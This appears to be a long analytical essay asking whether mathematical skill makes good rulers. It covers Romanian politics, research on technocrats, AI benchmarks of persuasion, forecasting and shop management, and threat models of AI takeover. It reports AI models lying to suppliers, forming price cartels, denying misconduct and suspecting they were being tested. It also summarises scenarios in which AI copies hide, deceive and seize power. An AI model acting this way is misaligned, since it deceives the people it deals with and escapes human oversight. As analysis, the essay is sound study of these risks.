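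Dan became president in 2025, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the previous election over suspected Russian interference. In the first round of the new election, he came second with 21%, less than one percentage point ahead of the third-placed candidate. If about 43,000 of his voters had chosen that candidate instead, he would have been eliminated. Several parties that had not supported him at first backed him in the second round, and he beat the nationalist George Simion with 53.6% of the vote.

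In Romania, the president nominates a prime minister, but parliament can reject the nominee. Dan's first choice, Ilie Bolojan, led a broad coalition that tried to reduce a very large budget deficit. His government lost a no-confidence vote in May 2026. Parliament then rejected three of Dan's nominees before accepting the diplomat Luca Niculescu in October, according to news.at's *Rumäniens Parlament bestätigt Minderheitsregierung*. caleaeuropeana.ro's *Nicușor Dan, către guvernul condus de Luca Niculescu* reports that the vote was 280 to 58. It ended five and a half months without a fully empowered government. Dan said the country had still kept functioning and the parties had cooperated on the most important matters.

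The three rejections may mean that Dan misjudged parliament, or that no nominee could have succeeded until the parties began to fear an early election. Some of Niculescu's votes probably came from parties that wanted to avoid an election, since only Simion's party was likely to gain from it. Dima (2026), in *Nicușor Dan explică „iluzia” guvernării PNL cu USR*, reports Dan's defence that the two reformist parties could not govern without talking to the Social Democrats, because no president can make up the difference between 30% and 50%. His arithmetic is right, and mathematical skill could not change it, but a more skilful negotiator might have found the missing votes sooner.

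Nicușor Dan's ratings fell quickly. In January 2026, 27.9% of Romanians trusted him, down from 34.8% in an earlier poll by the same firm (HotNews.ro, *Sondaj Inscop*). In May, 27.6% were satisfied with his work and 70.5% were dissatisfied, though more people thought he had tried to calm the dispute between the parties (49%) than thought he had made it worse (36%) (B1TV.ro, *SONDAJ*). In another survey, 44% would have voted to remove him from office and 51% to keep him (Dumitrescu, *Over half of Romanians would oppose dismissing president Nicușor Dan, survey says*). By July, Simion, the man he had beaten, was the most trusted politician in Romania (Popescu, 2026, *SONDAJ*).

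Romania's other political institutions were doing even worse. In the January poll, only 18% trusted the government and 12% parliament, though more than 60% trusted the church and the army. Ernst's *Social Democrats and president Nicușor Dan score high in latest poll* reported that in February only 33% of people in Bucharest had a good opinion of their former mayor, but every other politician in the poll scored lower. Just over half of Romanians were glad that the new government had ended the crisis, according to HotNews.ro's *SONDAJ INSCOP. Ce cred alegătorii PSD și PNL despre guvernul Niculescu*, but Mediafax's *Primul sondaj după instalarea guvernului Niculescu* (2026) reported in late October that 77% thought the country was going in the wrong direction.

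The political scientist Cristian Pîrvulescu, quoted in Fanatik's *De ce e lumea nemulțumită de Nicușor Dan la doar un an*, blames the dissatisfaction on the budget crisis Dan inherited rather than on personal failure, and says the prime minister's austerity inevitably made the president unpopular as well. Fanatik adds that by trying to stay neutral, Dan risks seeming absent when people want firm leadership. Both explanations are plausible. Circumstances probably account for most of his unpopularity, because any president would have faced the same deficit and parliament. But winning people over to painful measures is part of the job, and Dan has so far shown little sign of being unusually good at it.

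### Expert ministers and expert governments

Five careers are too few to separate a leader's ability from luck, but some researchers have compared many leaders. They have mostly studied technocrats, people who enter government because of their expertise rather than as elected or party politicians. Few technocrats are mathematicians, and most are economists, bankers or professors. Such expertise is closer to governing, so technocrats should if anything govern better than mathematicians would.

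The main difficulty is that experts often get the job when things are already going wrong. The political scientists Duncan McDonnell and Marco Valbruzzi counted only 24 technocrat-led governments in the 27 European Union countries between 1945 and mid-2013. Christopher Wratil and Giulia Pastorella later found that such governments were more likely to form during recessions and political scandals, when parties would rather let someone else take the blame.

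This can make an expert who has no effect on growth look either good or bad. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year but shrinks by 4% in a crisis, and half of any shortfall carries over to the next year. The shortfall in the crisis year is six points, so the next year's will be three, and the economy will shrink by 1% whoever is in charge. If an expert takes over after the crisis year, growth will be three points higher than the year before, but three points lower than under politicians who govern in normal times.

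Mario Monti's government in Italy shows how hard it is to make the comparison. Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, became prime minister in November 2011, when investors were demanding more than 7% interest to lend to Italy for ten years. The rate was much lower when he left office in 2013, but in the meantime the European Central Bank had promised to do whatever it took to save the euro. The economy shrank by about 3% in 2012, partly because of his austerity and partly because of a recession that had begun before he arrived. Monti took office without having to win an election, and when he ran in one in 2013, his coalition got about 10% of the vote.

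Axel Dreher and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting the education and former occupations of more than 500 heads of government in 73 countries between 1970 and 2002. Countries moved further towards free markets under former scientists, entrepreneurs and people trained in economics, and less under former union leaders. This suggests that a leader's background affects policy. But the researchers measured how far governments liberalised the economy, which people who dislike such reforms would not count as success. Voters who want these reforms may also be more likely to choose an economist.

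Beate Jochimsen and Sebastian Thomasius studied a narrower job, finance minister in the German states, between 1960 and 2009. Budget deficits tended to be smaller under ministers who had worked in finance before. All the ministers worked under similar laws, which makes the comparison fairer than one between countries. Their earlier finance work was also similar to a finance minister's job, so the result fits the research on transfer, in which practice helps most with similar work. It gives no reason to expect smaller deficits under a minister trained in number theory.

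Studying changes of leader that nobody chose is a better way to account for the effects of crises. Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol used data on more than 1,000 national leaders from 1875 to 2004, and focused on those who died naturally or left because of a fatal illness. The timing of these departures is close to random because it does not usually depend on the economy. The economists found that growth fell more after the loss of a highly educated leader than after the loss of a less educated one.

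Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu questioned that conclusion in 2016. They analysed national leaders again and added two other groups: American members of Congress who had won or lost very close elections, and Brazilian mayors whose accounts had been chosen for audit by lottery. Politicians with university degrees did not govern more prosperous countries or pass more laws, and they were no less corrupt. The disagreement suggests that any general benefit of education is small or depends on how one measures it. A degree is also a crude measure of ability, so we can learn little from either study about an extreme case like Villani.

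### Why five careers prove so little

Suppose three of the five mathematicians governed well, which is open to argument. If mathematicians succeed 70% of the time, the chance of exactly three successes in five is 31%. If they succeed 30% of the time, the chance is 13%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that the lower rate is correct and most mathematicians fail.

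Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the five as a random sample when they are well-known examples. Lazare Carnot, a mathematician and military engineer, organised the armies that saved the French Republic in 1793 and 1794. Sergio Fajardo, who has a doctorate in mathematics, was mayor of Medellín from 2004 to 2007 and won wide praise for his work in a violent and impoverished city. Replacing Laplace with Carnot and Villani with Fajardo would make the list look like a strong case for electing mathematicians. Failures are probably harder to find, because few people remember mathematicians who lost minor elections.

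This evidence leaves out mathematicians who never sought office, and we don't know how they would have done. Those who run may be better with people than most mathematicians, in which case the typical mathematician would do worse. But the laboratory study of managers found that people who wanted to be in charge were no better at it and may have been slightly worse, so some mathematicians who never ran might have governed better than those who did.

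Researchers could learn more from close elections. Villani lost his seat in 2022 by so few votes that the weather could have decided the result, and the same must be true of other scientists who narrowly won or lost. With several hundred such contests, researchers could compare places that barely elected a scientist with places that barely rejected one, and see which were better governed four years later.

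## Are AI systems that excel at mathematics also good at persuading, forecasting and managing?

AI systems are easier to study than politicians because researchers can give one system the same task hundreds of times and also give that task to people. If people or systems that are good at mathematics also tended to be good at ruling, the AI systems that now solve famous mathematical problems should do well at tasks closer to ruling.

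The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 followed several other results that year. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and Noahpinion reports that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and said it had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one as a calculation about black holes in very small universes, begun in 2003, that had been too laborious for physicists to finish. The same day, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence released a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that the start-up said it had used an unnamed Anthropic model. These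 November claims come from companies with products to sell and are too recent for much outside checking. Even without them, AI's record in mathematics would be extraordinary.

### Persuading strangers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. Some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which showed how much ratings would have changed without a discussion of the proposal.

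The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade by giving information.

| Human persuaders | Average change in ratings (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
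| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did about one point better with it, which could have been chance.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly because they wrote faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

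The AI's lead may therefore depend on typing. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a debater could have said more than 200 words in the time she took to type 54. In a spoken debate, which these experiments did not test, an AI would have to speak slowly enough for people to follow. It might still have more facts ready, but it would lose much of its lead.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p. Giving a few pence to a good cause is a very small sacrifice, so the experiment hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be much better than people at persuading others to act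 against their own interests.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

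Persuading a stranger once is also much easier than keeping a coalition together for years. Suppose a prime minister needs all five coalition partners to support each of ten bills, so she has to succeed 50 times in a row. If she has an independent 95% chance each time, all ten bills will pass only about 8% of the time. With a 99% chance, they will all pass about 61% of the time. A politician could get from 95% to 99% through favours she has done and promises she has kept, which a 14-minute conversation between strangers leaves out. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead might not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and they did not test experienced politicians.

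### Forecasting

In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still better than AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

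AI forecasters do well partly because they can do so much research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters to predict the pope's travels. Its author, a forecaster, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success. But he is cautious about the forecasting tournaments, comparing them to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

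One cup is weak evidence that AI has overtaken the best people. Five of the top ten entrants were AIs when he wrote, before the cup ended. If those ten were equally good and finished in random order, AIs would take first place and at least two of the next four places about a third of the time.

The result also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting, since only a large and lasting lead over people would do that. But the speed of the improvement is some evidence against their prediction, and so are some of the remaining faults. Telling the Future mentions that AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read. A system that ties with the best people despite such basic faults is probably not close to its limit.

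For a ruler, the main weakness of these tournaments is that they mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a government needs to know what will happen *if* it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told the essay's author that AI had probably improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

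Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government. Cities often hire more police when crime is rising, so a forecaster might correctly predict that cities which hire police next year will have more crime than those which don't. A mayor who concluded that hiring police causes crime would be wrong. To advise her, an AI would have to predict how her decision would affect crime. Nobody can check that prediction just by waiting, because they would see the crime rate only under the option she chose.

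### Running a shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text, while people from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, filled the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced that the discounts would end, but it brought them back within days. It also once claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

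The shop did much better later that year, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic used newer models, gave them better software and made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare. Adding a second AI as chief executive was less successful. The two AIs sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

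Some of the remaining mistakes would be alarming in a government. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper believed him, mistook the vote for an election of the chief executive, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar arrangement in its newsroom, the AI bought a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

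These trials had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and many of the customers were trying to trick the AI. The models are also old now. Simulations give more recent results. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes an early one in which the best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

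Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. Each model gets $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email and set prices. Some suppliers cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, and $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, Opus 5.5 made $9,235 and Fable 5.1 made $5,422.

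Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. If so, the best AI made about a quarter of what a skilled person could. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. Both the $63,000 and the five years are uncertain, because the first doesn't come from a person actually spending a year on the task, and the second assumes steady progress, while AI progress often speeds up or stalls.

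Several models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices had been about a fifth lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. But success did not require lying, since Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied. A liar may also do better in a one-year simulation than in a career, where suppliers talk to one another.

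Another problem with simulations is that a model may realise it is being tested. In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November. The model realised that it was in a test and even recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low rank may reflect poor management skills, or it may reflect the model's disbelief that the business was real.

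### Directing research

Managing research is the kind of management that AI companies know best and most want to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in September 2026 that the company had built an "automated research intern". The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI said people still set its research priorities. Anthropic said the same month that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

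These statements are compatible, because leading a project is different from deciding which projects are worth doing. A site manager can run the construction of a hospital without deciding whether the city needs one. Neither company compared its system with human research leaders on the same work. Both were reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude had led.

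In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. Denar adds that METR considered the estimate very uncertain. The estimate also measures only how much AI helps, and AI could help this much while people still made the decisions.

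Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, and found it weak at the kind of judgement a research director needs. Teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But the model tended to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work, and it was poor at judging which technical details mattered. No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A system with these faults could be an excellent assistant but, as a research director, could send a laboratory in the wrong direction for years.

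### Diplomacy and price wars

The board game Diplomacy tests both planning and negotiation. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported in *Science* that their AI, Cicero, had played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero's success may have come mostly from strategic skill rather than political skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually won because it chose better moves, though the people were better at persuading and deceiving each other. The game also has fixed rules and a limited set of moves, so a computer can work out the consequences of many plans in advance.

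Recent contests have fewer rules but no human players. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000 or so, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 had made more when each played alone. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It averaged $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it had no competitors.

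Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. A cartel is a simple coalition whose members have to be persuaded not to undercut each other, even though each would gain by doing so. So AI systems can already get rivals to cooperate for a while, at least when the rivals are other AIs. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so whether a model builds coalitions depends on what its developers have trained it to avoid as well as on its ability.

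### Do the abilities rise together?

Newer generations of AI models have mostly improved at mathematics, persuading, forecasting and managing together. The balance rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, and AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters in the same year that AI made its greatest advances in mathematics. But this doesn't show that one ability produces another, because newer models also have more computing power, more data and better software, which could improve each ability separately.

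Comparing models of about the same age is more informative, and it shows that the better model at reasoning is not always better at running a business. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were both leading models in September 2026. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of reasoning, against Astra's 57.2%, and an independent index of coding ability put them almost level. Yet Astra made almost three times as much money from its vending machine. Fable 5.2 is a more extreme case, since it finished a calculation that physicists had been unable to complete but ranked twelfth at running a vending machine.

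Other results point the other way. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and when it came out it also ran a vending machine better than rival models from OpenAI and Google. Small differences are weak evidence, because scores vary between runs. For example, Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but Andon Labs reports a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's score.

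These comparisons cover only a handful of models. A proper test would give every task to several dozen models released at about the same time and calculate the correlations between their scores on different tasks, as psychologists do with people. I expect the correlations would be positive, because every task requires a model to read carefully, reason and keep track of what it has done. But the gap between Astra and Fable suggests that they would be well below one, as they are among people. A company will therefore have to test its best mathematical model in a business to learn whether it can manage one.

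### Why mathematics came first

Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, suggests that AI does so well at mathematics and programming partly because people or computers can check the answers. A developer can have a model attempt a million proofs, use a program such as Lean to reject the faulty ones, and reward the model for the rest. No program can check in seconds whether a model has handled a cabinet crisis well. Fast feedback also makes some human skills easier to learn than others.

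The explanation fits forecasting quite well. Each question eventually has a clear answer, and developers don't always have to wait for it. They can give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, change its instructions and try again. They can also wipe the AI's memory between attempts, whereas a person who knows who won an election can't forget it. The explanation also fits AI's weakness at directing research, because it may take years to find out whether an idea was as original as it seemed.

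It fits managing less well. A bank balance is as easy to check as a proof, but it comes after a year in which the model has exchanged thousands of messages, and it doesn't show which message was the mistake. Anthropic also hadn't trained Claude to run a shop. It suspects that many of the errors came from training Claude to be helpful, which made the model behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A good manager often has to refuse requests that a good assistant would grant. Some of what looks like missing ability may therefore be a habit that other training could change.

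Persuasion is the clearest exception. Hackenburg and colleagues told commercial models what strategy to follow but did not train them to persuade, and the models still beat world champions. So at least one skill that matters in politics did not have to be trained in the experiment, probably because it draws on knowledge and fluent writing that the models already had for other purposes.

The skill of keeping a coalition together may not develop so easily. A model that practised it in simulations might also behave differently with real partners if it could tell them from simulated ones. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

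## Would ruling the world take superhuman ability?

In a simulated vending business, the best AI model earned about a quarter of what a skilled person might earn, and nobody has shown that a model can hold a coalition together. If ruling the world takes superhuman political skill, AI may be far from being able to do it. But people of ordinary ability have conquered countries, so AI might also gain power without being smarter than the people it rules.

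### Strength in numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without the superhuman powers on Bostrom's list. Karnofsky imagined a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. Its advantage would be that people could copy it. He asked only whether the copies could win, not why they would turn on people.

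Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could run around the clock, which is more than four times the hours of a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Together they would do about 1.3 billion years of full-time human work. They could also earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

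People could try to switch the computers off, so Karnofsky expected the AIs to behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might use payment, deceit or threats to get people to rent property for them, or run on a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From there they could make money, develop weapons and break into other computers, while AIs elsewhere waited for a chance to join them.

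Some of these assumptions look doubtful in 2026. AI systems already do some remote work well, such as programming, but their record at running shops suggests that they can't yet do all of it. By outside estimates, training the largest models of 2025 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. The number of copies that could be run doesn't shrink by the same factor, because smaller models need less compute to run.

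As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of a word, of training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. The computing used to train a model could therefore generate roughly three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

Suppose the model read 30 trillion tokens, so the same computing power could produce 90 trillion. A person who thought aloud at 150 words a minute, or about 200 tokens, would get through 24 million tokens in a 2,000-hour year. The computing power could therefore replace about 3.75 million such people. That is nearly twice the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, but only about 1/350 of Karnofsky's figure. If the model needed ten times as many tokens as a person, as it might if it reasoned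 at length before answering, the number would fall to 375,000. A company could reach much larger numbers by adding computers, though it would normally want those computers to work for its customers.

Copies are also less useful than the same number of different people, because they share their errors. If 101 advisers each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, that falls to 60%. A trick that works on one copy would also probably work on the rest.

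A large conspiracy is hard to hide, too. If each copy had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of giving the plot away, 100 copies would probably keep the secret, but 100,000 almost certainly would not. Karnofsky expected people to catch some AIs misbehaving, but he doubted that this would make the world stop using AI. He compared the situation to civil wars, which often break out quickly despite warning signs. He said little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could email one another. He makes a good case that machines could be dangerous without being geniuses, but it holds only if they can cooperate in secret on a huge scale.

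### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, thinks a newcomer might not need large numbers. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he points out that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage, defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, lost control of the city, and then captured it in 1521.

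Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that all three men were exceptional by nature, since it would be a strange coincidence for one small region to produce them at the same time. He thinks they had somewhat better technology and were somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he later described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A small force wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win a bigger one.

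Cortés's native allies did most of the fighting. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors. The archaeologist David Carballo says in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied warriors, food, local knowledge and a place to retreat to. The historian Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2023) that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

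Disease also helped the Spaniards. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, the Aztecs killed half of them as they fled the capital in June 1520, but smallpox then struck the city and killed the new Aztec leader. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports and had excellent ships, so his success is weaker evidence about taking over a whole country.

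Historians and Kokotajlo also disagree about weapons. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall counts Spanish steel, disease and political rivalries among the causes of the Aztec defeat. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. That is a fair point about armour, but it doesn't apply to swords or horses.

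Luck mattered too. The historian Cervantes, quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders*, thinks the Aztecs could have finished off the Spaniards as they fled. Kokotajlo guesses that about half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

The conquests are good evidence that a newcomer can take over a state without superhuman ability, if the state has enemies who will help. A machine could gain power similarly by advising one side in a human conflict. Kokotajlo suggests that such advisers might become the real rulers, with some people putting down rebellions by others. Carballo explains that the Tlaxcaltecs didn't expect their Spanish allies to impose direct control, because victorious cities in their region usually collected taxes and left local politics and religion alone. People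 who accepted a machine's help might be just as wrong about what it would do after they won.

Ruling the whole world would be harder than ruling one country, and nobody has ever done it. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, then split within a generation in a war of succession. An AI needs no heir and can send orders around the world in a second, so it might avoid some of the problems that broke up empires. But the more countries it controlled, the more reason the others would have to unite against it, probably with AI advisers of their own.

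### Firms run by AI

A company has also conquered a country. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company persuaded the commander of the Bengali army to change sides before the Battle of Plassey, and by 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Patel expects AI to gain power more peacefully, through automated firms that outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism.

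Suppose a freight company replaces its dispatchers, accountants and managers with AI. It can open an office in a new city by copying the AI staff of an existing one. If its prices are 10% lower, customers will switch without anyone having to persuade them. Its rivals then have to automate or close. The AI doesn't need exceptional political skill, or even to be better at dispatching than the best human, as long as it is good enough and much cheaper.

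But the power may go to the AI systems' owners. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI systems probably won't receive wages, since they don't need them as a reason to work. If people own the systems, people will also get the profits. A freight company run entirely by AI might therefore make its shareholders powerful while the AI owned nothing.

A dominant firm is also subject to the law. The East India Company had its own army, but the British government took over its territories in 1858. Governments can tax an automated firm, break it up or require it to employ people. Patel's firms could therefore rule only if they gained influence over governments, or if governments came to depend on AI as much as the firms did.

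### Handing over one decision at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how both could happen without a plot or sudden advance. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials, police and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

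If AI did this work better or more cheaply, people would lose much of that influence even if they kept their votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. They also think fixing one problem may worsen another. For example, if a government taxed AI firms and gave everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

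Each step can make sense to the people who take it. Suppose two airlines each earn £10 million a year while human managers approve every important decision. If only one lets AI decide, it earns £14 million and its rival earns £5 million. If both do, each earns £9 million. Each airline earns more by handing over its decisions, whatever its rival does, yet both end up poorer than before. A government could prevent this by requiring both to keep human managers. This would be harder if one airline were foreign, and hardest if the rivals were the armies of two countries.

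The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the processes that would speed up people's loss of influence but leave out the resistance that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and simple dislike of being told what to do. People also react to what they expect, so workers who believed that machines were about to replace them might strike or elect a hostile government years before the machines were ready. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from this reaction.

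He is right that people sometimes refuse a useful technology. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although they could still produce electricity. But that followed decades of protest and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. People who gradually hand over their decisions to AI may never have a comparable accident to protest about, especially if services improve. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Neither paper gives a way to estimate whether resistance would succeed.

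### Power needs more than intelligence

Grace gives other reasons to doubt that intelligence would bring machines power. She argues that people get most of their power from the society they live in. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. A machine would also need the rights, jobs and relationships that let a person use what society offers, and people could refuse to grant them.

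Even in science, a single genius adds little to what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and Grace remarks that having the mathematician John von Neumann work on it did not make it quick. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to invent overwhelming weapons by itself.

This argument works better against a lone machine than against Karnofsky's millions of copies, as Grace recognises. She says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they devote to gaining power for themselves. If copies did the work of 3.75 million people but put only 1% of their effort into their own schemes, that effort would equal the work of 37,500 people. That is enough to do serious harm, but hardly enough to defeat every government on Earth. If the number of copies grew a hundredfold and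 the percentage stayed the same, the threat would be much larger, though people would have had longer to learn how to deal with it.

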